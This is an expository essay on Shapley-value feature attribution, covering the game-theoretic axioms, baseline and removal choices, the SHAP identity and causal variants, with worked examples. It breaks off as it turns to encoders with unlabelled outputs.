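# Shapley-value feature attribution without a reference label: what it means for attributions to sum to a model's output

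## The Shapley value and how a model is turned into a game

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing an amount among the participants who jointly produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, and economists use it to split costs and profits. Machine-learning researchers use it for feature attribution, dividing one output of a trained model, such as a credit score, among input features such as income, age and outstanding debt. Each feature gets a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the output and some starting point.

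A model's output is usually meant to match a specific outcome, called the label. The lender built the credit score to predict whether the applicant repays, so repayment is the label. Many outputs have no label. An image encoder turns a photograph into several hundred numbers, none of which stands for anything in particular. An anomaly detector may score a bank transfer that nobody has classified as fraud or not fraud. Shapley values can still be computed for these outputs, and the attributions still add up exactly, but the meaning of the sum depends on how someone set up the division of the output among the features.

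### Sharing a bill

Three neighbours, A, B and C, need heating oil. Each would pay 400 euros for a separate delivery. The supplier charges less for joint deliveries: 710 euros for A and B together, 720 for A and C, 730 for B and C, and 1,080 for all three. They order together and must split the 1,080 euros.

These prices make up a cooperative game. A cooperative game has a set of players and a payoff function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the players. Three players have eight subsets, counting the empty one, and v(nobody) is 0 because there is no bill if nobody orders. (The number is customarily called a "payoff" even when it is a cost, as it is here.) The total that the players divide is v(everybody) minus v(nobody).

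A natural charge for each neighbour is the amount she adds to the bill, which is the price for a group that includes her minus the price for the same group without her. Game theorists call this her marginal contribution to the group. It depends on who has already signed up. For example, A adds 400 euros if she comes first and 350 if she comes last. Shapley's solution is to average each neighbour's marginal contribution over every order in which the neighbours could sign up.

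| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 400 | 310 | 370 |
| A, C, B | 400 | 360 | 320 |
| B, A, C | 310 | 400 | 370 |
| B, C, A | 350 | 400 | 330 |
| C, A, B | 320 | 360 | 400 |
| C, B, A | 350 | 330 | 400 |
| Average | 355 | 360 | 365 |

Every row adds up to 1,080, the price for all three, because each entry is the change in the bill when one person arrives. The averages therefore add up to 1,080 as well. A pays least because her order combines most cheaply with the others'.

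With n players, the share of player i is

$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-v(P_i(\pi))\big],$$

where the sum runs over all n! orders π and P_i(π) is the set of players who come before i in that order. Many of these terms repeat, because player i's contribution depends only on who is ahead of her and not on how they lined up. Collecting the repeats gives the other standard form:

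$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\not\ni i}w(S)\,\Delta_i(S),\qquad w(S)=\frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}.$$

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves player i out, |S| is the number of players in S, and Δ_i(S) is player i's marginal contribution to S, which is the payoff of S with i added minus the payoff of S alone. w(S) is the weight on that contribution. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* derive the weights by counting orders. The players in S can line up ahead of i in |S|! ways, and the remaining players can line up behind i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. In the oil example, nobody is ahead of A in two of the six orders, B alone is ahead in one, C alone in one, and both in two. A's share is therefore 400/3 + 310/6 + 320/6 + 350/3 = 355, as before.

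The sum gets long quickly, and with 30 players each share takes more than 500 million differences. For models with many features, programs therefore usually approximate the shares, for instance by averaging over a random sample of orders. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes this method and its sampling error.

### The four axioms

Averaging over arrival orders looks reasonable, but so do other rules. The case for this one rests on four axioms, which Endriss (2025), in *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, presents in the now standard form:

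- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total. Much of the machine-learning literature calls this completeness.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every subset that contains neither of them get equal shares.
- Null player (or dummy): a player who never changes the payoff gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games have the same players, and a third game pays for each subset the sum of what those two pay, then each player's share in the third game is the sum of her shares in the other two.

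Shapley himself used three axioms. The efficiency axiom, as stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, already covers null players because it requires that if the members of a group T alone determine every payoff, they divide all of v(T) among themselves.

A method of dividing the total among players can easily fail to satisfy efficiency. For example, the Banzhaf value is the plain average of a player's marginal contributions over all subsets of the other players. Endriss computes it for a three-player game with a total of 10, and the shares sum to 12.

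The oil bill illustrates additivity. It is the sum of two games, one in which each neighbour pays 400 euros regardless of who else joins, and one that contains only the discount: nothing for a single neighbour, 90 euros for A and B, 80 for A and C, 70 for B and C, and 120 for all three. The lecture notes work through a game with these numbers and arrive at 45, 40 and 35 for A, B and C. Subtracting these from 400 gives the same shares of the bill as before, so each neighbour pays the same amount whether the group divides the bill or the saving.

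Game theorists usually assume that the empty subset has a payoff of zero, but with models it seldom does. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) notes that subtracting the empty subset's payoff, v(nobody), from every payoff makes it zero without changing any marginal contribution. The players then divide v(everybody) minus v(nobody), which is why the total is defined as that difference.

### Why only one rule satisfies them

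To see how much choice the four axioms leave in dividing the payoff, we can start with a simple game. The payoff is c if every member of a chosen group T is present, and 0 otherwise. When c is 1, this is called a unanimity game, and other values of c scale it.

A player outside T never changes the payoff, so by the null player axiom that player gets zero. Adding any one member of T to a subset that lacks at least one other member still leaves T incomplete. Any two members are therefore interchangeable, and by symmetry all members of T get the same share. By efficiency the shares add up to c. The axioms therefore allow only one division, in which each member of T gets c/|T|, or 1/|T| when the payoff is 1.

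The next step is to write an arbitrary game as a sum of unanimity games, one for each non-empty group T. The required weights follow from the bottom up:

$$c_T=v(T)-\sum_{\emptyset\neq R\subsetneq T}c_R.$$

The weight of a group is its payoff minus the sum of the weights of the smaller groups inside it. In the discount game, the single neighbours have weight 0 and the pairs have weights 90, 80 and 70. The three together have weight 120 − 240 = −120, because the pairwise discounts overlap and the supplier does not grant all of them at once. The weights are unique, since each equation determines one new weight once the smaller groups' weights are known.

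Additivity does the rest. A player's share in the whole game is the sum of her shares in the unanimity games, so

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

For A this gives 90/2 + 80/2 − 120/3 = 45, the same as the average over arrival orders.

So at most one rule satisfies the axioms, and the average over orders does satisfy them. In each order, the players' contributions add up to the total, so their averages do too. A null player adds zero in every order, so its average is zero. Swapping two interchangeable players in an order also swaps their contributions, so their averages over all orders are equal. Finally, a player's marginal contribution in a sum of games is the sum of its marginal contributions in the individual games, so the averages add in the same way.

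The last formula also shows how the axioms divide joint effects. The rule splits any effect that a group produces only as a group equally among its members. If two features matter only in combination, each gets half of their joint effect, and a reader can't tell from the two numbers whether the features act together or separately.

The argument relies mostly on additivity, which is also the axiom that people question. Endriss calls the other three convincing and expects some to disagree with this one. According to the lecture notes, additivity is reasonable when a payoff is an expected value or when two bills pay for two separate services, but doubtful when playing two games at once might change how people behave. That doubt doesn't apply when the game is a model, because features have no behavior to change. Another objection is that additivity compares different games, while someone explaining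 one prediction has only one. Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989) partly answers this objection by proving that the axioms need to hold only for games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the game in question, where a subgame is what remains when some players stay out.

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced additivity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity, and showed that the Shapley value is still the only way to divide the total that also satisfies symmetry and efficiency. Strong monotonicity means that if a player's marginal contribution to every subset is at least as large in one game as in another, her share must be at least as large too. Young points out that his proof needs only a weaker condition in place of strong monotonicity, that a player's share depends only on her own marginal contributions.

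### From a model to a game

A model is a function f that takes a list of features and returns a number. To explain its output f(x) for one input x, the analyst treats the features as the players in a game. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) describe the analogy with cost sharing, in which the model corresponds to the cost function, the features to the people who share the cost, and the attributions to their cost shares.

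A model is only loosely analogous to a game. Shapley's assumptions, taken from earlier game theory, include that utility is objective and transferable, which is reasonable for money. In a model nobody receives or pays a share, so fairness cannot be the reason for dividing the output this way, and the axioms need to make sense as properties of a description. Sundararajan and Najmi defend them as such. They treat efficiency as part of framing the problem, since the aim is to apportion the whole difference. They justify linearity by calling attributions "a kind of forced linearization of the function", so the description should preserve any additive structure the function already has.

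The payoff function is harder to define. The supplier quoted a price for every group of neighbours, but a credit model gives no score for "income and age, but no debt", because most models need a value for every feature. The analyst therefore has to choose a baseline, which is the input, or distribution of inputs, that supplies values for the removed features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices: a vector of zeros, the average input, inputs drawn from the training data, or a baseline designed for the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image.

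With a single baseline input r, the payoff of S is the model's output on a composite input that has x's values for the features in S and r's values for the rest. When S is empty, the composite input is r, so the payoff is f(r).

With a distribution of inputs there are two ways to average. Marginal removal ignores any dependence between the removed features and the ones that stay:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big].$$

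Here X is an input drawn at random and S̄ is the set of removed features. In practice one takes, say, a thousand people from the data, replaces their values for the features in S with the applicant's, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. Some of the resulting feature combinations may be impossible, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years of employment.

Conditional removal respects the dependence:

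$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

The average now runs only over people who share the applicant's values for the features in S. This avoids impossible combinations, but with many features hardly anyone in the data matches, so the analyst has to estimate the average with another model. Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional payoffs agree only when the features are independent.

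A toy example by Merrick and Taly illustrates both. A removals firm scores job applicants from 0 to 1 on two features, whether they are male and whether they lift well. The model ignores lifting and outputs 1 for men and 0 for women. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women, none of whom lift well. The average output is therefore 0.9. The output for a man who lifts well is 1, which leaves 0.1 to divide between the two features.

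Under marginal removal, knowing that the applicant lifts well leaves the payoff at 0.9, because the model's output is still averaged over both sexes. Knowing that he is male raises the payoff from 0.9 to 1 whichever feature comes first, so sex gets 0.1 and lifting gets 0. Under conditional removal, knowing that the applicant lifts well tells us he is a man, since every good lifter in this population is one. Whichever feature comes first raises the payoff from 0.9 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.05.

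Both answers satisfy all four axioms and sum to 0.1. Under conditional removal, lifting gets 0.05 although the model never uses it. This does not break the null player axiom, because lifting changes the value of the payoff function v. Sundararajan and Najmi stress that the axioms hold for v and need not carry over to the model f.

Changing the baseline also changes the total. Merrick and Taly also compute the case in which all four combinations of features are equally likely. The average output drops to 0.5, so the attributions for the same applicant now sum to 0.5, all of it assigned to sex. If the baseline is instead one woman who does not lift well, the total is 1.

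### The SHAP identity

When the zero is the model's average output, the efficiency axiom takes the form that most users of attributions know:

$$f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i.$$

This is called the SHAP identity, after SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the method Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves it from the payoff function. The payoff is f(x) when every feature is present and the average output when none is. When features are added one at a time, in any order, the intermediate payoffs cancel in the sum of the features' contributions, leaving f(x) minus the average output.

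Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients, using ten features to predict a measure of disease progression a year later. Only three features had non-zero coefficients: 399 for body mass index, 291 for one blood serum measurement and 4.9 for blood pressure. For a linear model under marginal removal, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the feature's value minus its average. Suppose a patient's body mass index is 0.05 above average in the scaled units of the data, their serum value is 0.02 below average, and their blood pressure is average. Body mass index gets about +20, the serum measurement about −6, and the other eight features zero. These attributions sum to about 14, which is how far the patient's prediction is above the average prediction.

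The sum of the attributions depends only on the payoff with all features and the payoff with none, because the other payoffs cancel. Replacing those other payoffs with arbitrary numbers would change the attributions but not their sum. The identity therefore holds for good and bad models, and for sensible and senseless ways of removing features. Checking it can reveal a programming error or a poor approximation, but not whether 20 points was the right amount for body mass index.

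### What Lundberg and Lee took over from Shapley

Lundberg and Lee credit three earlier methods that already used the Shapley value in machine learning, including one that retrains the model on every subset of features and one that averages over samples from the training data. They started by observing that these methods, and three others not based on game theory, all produce explanations made up of a constant plus one number per feature. They then asked which method of this form has certain desirable properties, and took the answer from game theory.

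"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" takes its formula from Shapley and its uniqueness argument from Young. Its "local accuracy" property is efficiency, which here means that the attributions sum to the model's output measured from a constant baseline. Its "consistency" property is Young's strong monotonicity, restated for models: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same whatever other features are present, the feature's attribution should not fall. A third property, "missingness", gives zero to features that are absent from the input being explained. It is mostly bookkeeping needed to translate from games to models. It differs from the null player axiom, which concerns features that are present but make no difference.

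They left symmetry out, on the ground that consistency implied it. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, shows that it does not, and that the theorem is false without it. A simple rule makes the point. Always use the same arrival order, say alphabetical, and give each feature whatever it adds at its turn. The attributions sum correctly, absent features get nothing, and a feature whose contributions grow never loses. Yet in the oil bill this rule would charge the neighbours by the first row of the table, 400, 310 and 370, and two identical features could get quite different numbers. With symmetry restored the theorem stands. (The formula printed in the theorem also combines the weights for subsets without the feature with differences for subsets that include it. Lundberg and Lee's earlier formula, for the retraining method, has them right.)

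Shapley's theory starts from a game whose payoff function is already specified, so Lundberg and Lee had to choose one. They chose the conditional expectation. To make it computable, they often approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, which turns it into marginal removal. Neither choice follows from the axioms, since the uniqueness theorem applies only once the game is fixed.

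### Three jobs for a label

Attribution methods use labels in different ways, so an output can have a label for some purposes only. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) sorts the methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Its examples of model behaviour, the probability of the true class and the model's loss, both involve a label. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a longer treatment of the same framework, fits 26 existing methods into it.

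One use of a label is to specify which output to explain. A classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand classes returns a thousand scores, but the payoff function needs a single number. Choosing "cat" selects the cat score, and each attribution is then the amount that a feature, such as an ear, added to that score. This doesn't require knowing what the photograph shows. Similarly, a bank can explain a credit score on the day of the application, before anyone knows whether the applicant will repay.

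A label can also be used to compute a loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the observed outcome. The analyst can then divide the loss or the accuracy among the features. Statisticians did something similar before anyone explained single predictions this way. Sundararajan and Najmi describe work that divides R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a linear regression accounts for, by refitting the regression on every subset of features. Their own diabetes model accounts for 35% of the variance, and dividing that 35% would require the patients' recorded disease progression. A high score in this kind of division means that the feature helped the model predict accurately, whereas in a division of the output, a feature can get a large attribution for pushing the prediction in the wrong direction.

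Labels are of limited use for the remaining job, which is checking whether the attributions are correct. A patient's label records how the disease progressed, not how much of the prediction was due to body mass index. At best it allows an indirect check, such as deleting the features with the largest attributions and seeing whether the model's accuracy drops. Merrick and Taly cite the difficulty of evaluating attributions empirically as a reason why several methods rely on axioms instead. They test methods on models small enough that the right answer is easy to guess, like the one for the removals firm.

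So an ordinary SHAP explanation needs the name but not the loss or the truth. When there is no name, as with the image encoder, the analyst must first define a target function, a scalar function of the model's output, to replace the score for "cat". The attributions then explain whichever function the analyst chose.

### What to ask of any division

In the heating oil example, the meaning of the shares is clear. They divide a bill in euros, measured relative to placing no order. The bill could have been higher or lower, and the neighbours will use the shares to decide what each of them pays. Feature attributions need the same information: what quantity is divided, its unit, its baseline, how it could have differed, and what the shares will be used for. Without a label, some of this tends to be missing.

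The analyst first chooses what to divide among the features, such as a prediction, a loss, a distance or the probability that a model assigns to its own words, and then chooses the unit to express it in. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) examined models that can report their result as a probability, as log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence) or as a plain accept or reject. Although all three express the same prediction, their attributions disagreed on the baseline, the sign of some features' contributions and which feature mattered most. A named outcome at least suggests which unit a reader cares about.

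Attributions are measured from the payoff with all features removed. For the male applicant at the removals firm, that payoff was 0.9, 0.5 or 0 depending on the baseline, so "sex contributed 0.1" was correct when it was 0.9 and "sex contributed 1" was correct when it was 0.

The way a score is defined can fix the sum of the attributions in advance. If we rescale a score so that the full input always gets 1 and the baseline always gets 0, the attributions will sum to 1 for every input and every model. The individual attributions may still be informative, but their sum is not a finding about the input.

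A final question is whether anyone has used the attributions for a task, such as finding a fault, predicting what the model will do next or deciding which feature to measure, and has measured how well they worked. Lundberg and Lee report user studies in which their attributions agreed better with human intuition than those of earlier methods. These studies test agreement with people's expectations, but people would most want an explanation of a model that works in an unexpected way.

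## A single score with several valid divisions

Suppose a model has two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second is an exact copy of the first. This can happen when a database stores one yes-or-no answer in two columns. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second, so f(x1, x2) = x1. For the input (1, 1) it outputs 1. How much of that output should each feature get?

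*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) used this example to compare marginal and conditional removal. Using either (0, 0) or (1, 1) as a single-input baseline gives two more games.

| Removal rule | No features | x1 only | x2 only | Both | x1 gets | x2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
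| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The "x2 only" column accounts for the difference between the first two rows. Conditional removal averages over inputs with x2 = 1. In those inputs x1 is also 1, so the payoff is 1. Marginal removal still averages over both values of x1, so the payoff stays at 0.5.

All four divisions satisfy the axioms. In every row the attributions add up to the total, as efficiency requires. Features that never change the payoff get zero, as the null player axiom requires. These are x2 in the marginal game and with baseline (0, 0), and both features with baseline (1, 1). In the conditional game x2 is not a null player, because adding it first raises the payoff from 0.5 to 1. Symmetry requires equal attributions when each feature alone has the same payoff, and the attributions are equal in the two cases where this holds,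 the conditional game and baseline (1, 1).

The marginal and baseline rows of the table also satisfy additivity, which relates the attributions of different games. Half of all inputs are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), so each payoff in the marginal row is the average of the corresponding payoffs in the two baseline rows. The marginal attributions, (0.5, 0), are likewise the average of the baseline attributions, (1, 0) and (0, 0).

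The uniqueness theorem therefore gives one division per row but no basis for choosing a row. A label wouldn't help with that choice either, because x1 and x2 are identical columns and so predict any outcome equally well.

### The many Shapley values

Published methods differ in the same way, even when their attributions are computed exactly. In Merrick and Taly's second model, the removals firm hires only men who lift well. For a man who lifts well, conditional removal assigns 0.028 to sex and 0.472 to lifting, while marginal removal assigns 0.05 and 0.45. A method that draws each removed feature separately from its own distribution assigns 0.075 and 0.475. One that treats all four combinations of features as equally likely assigns 0.375 to each feature.

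Sundararajan and Najmi concluded from a catalogue of such methods that their variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a justification for any one of them. They focused on conditional removal, and found that it gives poor attributions when the analyst estimates the averages directly from the data. If no other patient in a data set shares any of one patient's exact measurements, any single measurement identifies that patient. The first feature added then gets the entire difference from the average, and the rest get nothing. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same amount, whatever the model does. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to their diabetes data, all ten features got identical attributions, including the seven that the model ignores. Counting patients with similar values as matches reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on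 how similar the values must be.

Conditional attributions can also move in the opposite direction to the output. Another of their models outputs 100x + y, and the data consist of three equally common inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers the attribution of y from about +16.1 to −7.9. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1 in these data, so it indicates a high output.

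Sundararajan and Najmi responded by stating the axioms for the model f instead of the payoff function v. They added two conditions to the usual four. The first is that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its attribution. The second is that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. They proved that, for a given baseline input, the Shapley value of the game with that single baseline is the only method that meets all these conditions.

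This result is stronger than the original theorem because it rules out conditional removal, but it doesn't determine the baseline, and it depends on which extra conditions one finds natural. If the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, one might want attributions proportional to the features' values. Replacing the condition about rising features with this one makes integrated gradients the unique method. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For the model (x1 + x2)³ at the input (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, the Shapley value divides the output of 216 into 170 and 46, while integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36.

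### Compared with what?

The two baseline rows of the table show comparisons with different baselines. The output is 1 higher than at (0, 0), and x1 accounts for all of that difference. Compared with (1, 1), the output is unchanged, so x1 gets an attribution of 0. The marginal attribution of 0.5 is the average of these two values and isn't correct for either comparison.

Merrick and Taly proved that the marginal attributions are always the average of the attributions computed against each single input in the data. They propose that the person asking for an explanation should deliberately choose the comparison and state it in the question. To explain why a student's essay got a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, not with all essays.

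They tried this on a loan applicant whom a model had rejected, with a predicted default risk of 0.28. When they compared the applicant with all applications, whose average predicted risk was 0.14, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00. When they used only accepted applications, whose average was 0.05, the same features got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Anyone who saw only the first comparison would have concluded that these features had nothing to do with the rejection.

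An average over many comparisons can also hide large effects that cancel out. In Merrick and Taly's model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day got an average attribution of only 3 rentals for a prediction of 210. But it had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual reference inputs, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Merrick and Taly recommend reporting the spread of the attributions, or grouping reference inputs that lead to similar ones.

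*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) adds that the average output may be a poor comparison because there may be no real input that produces it. In the copied-feature example, the average is 0.5, but the model outputs only 0 or 1. A chosen baseline avoids this problem and can fit the reader's situation. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan refusal with a baseline that matches the applicant on everything she cannot change, such as her age. Those features then get zero, and the whole difference between her output and the baseline's is divided among features she might be able to change. When no baseline stands out, they average over many.

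### True to the model or true to the data

The choice between the first two rows of the table has caused a longer dispute. Many of the papers call marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational".

Janzing and colleagues make a causal case for marginal removal. They distinguish a person's features from the numbers that someone enters into a program. We may not know how the features affect one another, but the entries do cause the output, and someone can change one entry without changing the others. They define an entry's effect as what happens to the output when someone sets that entry to a given value and the others vary as they normally do, and they show that the average output after this intervention is exactly the marginal payoff. In the copied-feature example, changing the second entry never changes the output, so x2 should get zero. In an audit, conditional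 removal may give a large attribution to a feature that a regulator has forbidden, even if the model doesn't use it.

The best argument for conditional removal is that two models that agree on all the data deserve the same explanation, as Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. A second model, g(x1, x2) = x2, gives the same output as f on every input that can occur. Marginal removal gives (0.5, 0) for f and (0, 0.5) for g, while conditional removal gives (0.25, 0.25) for both. If x1 recorded a person's sex and x2 were a perfect proxy for it, g would discriminate as much as f, but its marginal attribution for sex would be zero.

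They showed that this can happen in practice. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its average marginal attribution for sex dropped to zero, while the conditional attributions hardly changed.

The unrealistic inputs that marginal removal creates can also distort the attributions. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label pictures with many random black pixels as dogs. If black pixels replace the removed ones, this tendency will distort the explanation for a photograph of a real dog. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues measured such errors on artificial data with 20 features, where the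 outliers were points whose first five features contradicted the rest. A detector found every outlier, but marginal removal failed to give those five features the five largest attributions for a quarter of the outliers in data with little noise and two-thirds in noisier data. Conditional removal made far fewer mistakes.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the output on an impossible input such as (1, 0) matters. It does if the two columns might differ, for instance because a clerk corrects one and forgets the other. Then f and g would give different outputs, and the marginal attributions show which column each model depends on. If the columns can never differ, no decision will depend on which one the model uses.

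Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice of rule should depend on the purpose. In their first test, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, then replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the feature that had the largest attribution. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal attributions. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal attribution is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average.

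For the second task, a search for genes, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. The conditional attributions ranked more of the 40 true genes near the top because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. This is useful to a researcher deciding which genes to test next. Chen and colleagues note that fitting a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and then using marginal removal, can also produce this effect.

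A drawback of spreading credit is that the attributions depend on how many columns the analyst counts as players. If the copied-feature data held ten identical columns, conditional removal would give each of them 0.05. Kumar and colleagues show that a redundant column also changes the attributions of unrelated features. Take a model that outputs 1 only when features A and B are both 1, where each feature is 1 half the time, independently of the other. When both are 1, each gets an attribution of 0.375. Adding C, an exact copy of B, doesn't change the model's behaviour, but A now gets 0.417, while B and C get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together.

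Researchers have not settled on one rule for dividing the score. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* described the marginal view as dominant in recent work and in the most common software, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* called the conditional version standard. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and ask authors to report the payoff function and baseline with their results.

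### Adding causal knowledge

Conditional removal can mislead even someone who cares only about the data. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a doctor who tests for diabetes by measuring the blood glucose of a patient who ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise glucose, and in their example breakfast has no effect on diabetes. By their equations, a glucose reading of 125 implies about a 96% chance of diabetes if the carbohydrate intake was 20, but only about 3% if it was 60, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This is correct as a prediction, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the breakfast protects the patient from diabetes.

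Their remedy is to intervene on the other features instead of observing them, which requires knowing what causes what. Breakfast then gets an attribution of zero. But the remedy gives up efficiency. In this example, the new attributions generally don't add up to the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average, because each contribution uses a different starting point and the intermediate terms no longer cancel.

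Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep efficiency and give up symmetry. Instead of weighting all arrival orders equally, they let the analyst choose a weight w(π) for each order π, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}(v)=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\big[v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-v(P_i(\pi))\big].$$

Efficiency and the null player axiom hold for the same reasons as before, but symmetry can fail when the weights are unequal. Frye, Rowat and Feige see the loss of symmetry as an advantage when two features carry the same information and one causes the other, because the analyst may want to credit the cause alone.

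In the copied-feature example with conditional removal, the feature added first gets 0.5 and the other gets zero. Because x2 is a copy of x1, the causal order puts x1 first and gives (0.5, 0). If x1 were the copy instead, the result would be (0, 0.5), and all the credit would go to x2, which the model doesn't use but which determines x1, the feature it does use.

The analyst can also put effects before causes, which helps in testing for discrimination. Frye, Rowat and Feige simulated two sets of university admissions. In the first, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, and the gap arose only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the second, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. They put department before gender, so gender got credit only for what it added once the department was known. Gender's attribution vanished for the model trained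 on the first set but not for the model trained on the second. Its ordinary Shapley values were non-zero for both models. This test does use labels, because it averages the attributions for each applicant's actual outcome.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, uses the same formula to argue against conditional removal. With two features, the conditional attributions are the average of the asymmetric attributions for the two possible causal directions. In the example, (0.25, 0.25) is the average of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal treats a correlation as if each feature caused the other, and calls the method fundamentally unsound. But every two-player Shapley value, including the marginal one, is an average over two orders, so the objection applies only to someone who reads the orders as causal claims. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues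 defend conditional attributions as measures of the information in each feature.

Attributions can use causal knowledge and still preserve symmetry. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) builds that knowledge into the payoff function by setting features to their values and letting the features that depend on them change accordingly. When x2 is the copy, setting it leaves x1 unchanged, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0. When x1 is the copy, setting either feature makes the output 1, so each gets 0.25.

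The software package described in *shapr* (2025) offers asymmetric and causal Shapley values to users who can supply at least a partial causal order. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses asymmetric values to measure the importance of genes alongside clinical features, and *Beyond Shapley* (2026) explores faster ways to compute these values.

### Do the axioms apply to features?

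Neighbours who order oil together can treat the Shapley axioms as terms of a negotiation, because anyone who thinks her share of the bill is too high can order alone. This reason for adopting the axioms does not apply to feature attribution, because features cannot negotiate.

Kumar and colleagues direct this criticism mainly at additivity. They call the sum of two games "not especially meaningful" and quote a game theory textbook that describes the axiom as mathematically convenient. Defenders can reply that sums of games arise naturally with models. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, and with marginal removal, its attributions are the averages of the trees' attributions. Merrick and Taly's result about averaging over baselines also relies on additivity. Kumar and colleagues accept that the axiom suits models that are sums.

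They consider it much less suitable for a model that multiplies its features. Suppose the features are independent and each averages zero. The average output is then zero whenever a feature is missing, so the payoff stays zero until the last feature arrives, and all features get equal shares. For three features with values 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets a third, although their values differ by a factor of up to 100. It is fair to object that equal shares hide this difference from a reader, but additivity isn't the cause. The three features are interchangeable in this game, so symmetry and efficiency alone force the equal split.

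*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to the subsets of features that Shapley values count. Shapley's theory allows any group of players to form, but the paper argues that some sets of features should not count when assigning importance. Counting them is one reason why Shapley values can give zero to a relevant feature and a non-zero amount to an irrelevant one.

Kumar and colleagues also call the choice of removal rule a catch-22, because both rules have serious drawbacks. Chen and colleagues reply that having two rules is no flaw if each suits a different purpose. Kumar and colleagues also object that asymmetric values depend heavily on how much causal knowledge the analyst puts in. Rozenfeld responds that leaving this knowledge out doesn't make an attribution neutral, because the attribution then relies on the removal rule's assumptions about how the features are related.

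## An encoder that outputs unnamed numbers

A credit model returns one number, and everyone involved knows what it should measure, whereas an encoder returns a list of numbers without names. Suppose a company has a million photographs and no captions. It can train an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses each photograph into a short list of numbers, called the representation, and the decoder rebuilds the photograph from that list. After training, the company keeps only the encoder, because the representation is useful for other jobs, such as grouping similar photographs or training a small classifier on a few hundred of them once somebody has captioned them.

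Which pixels mattered for the representation of one particular photograph? The Shapley value divides a single number, and the encoder has produced several hundred.

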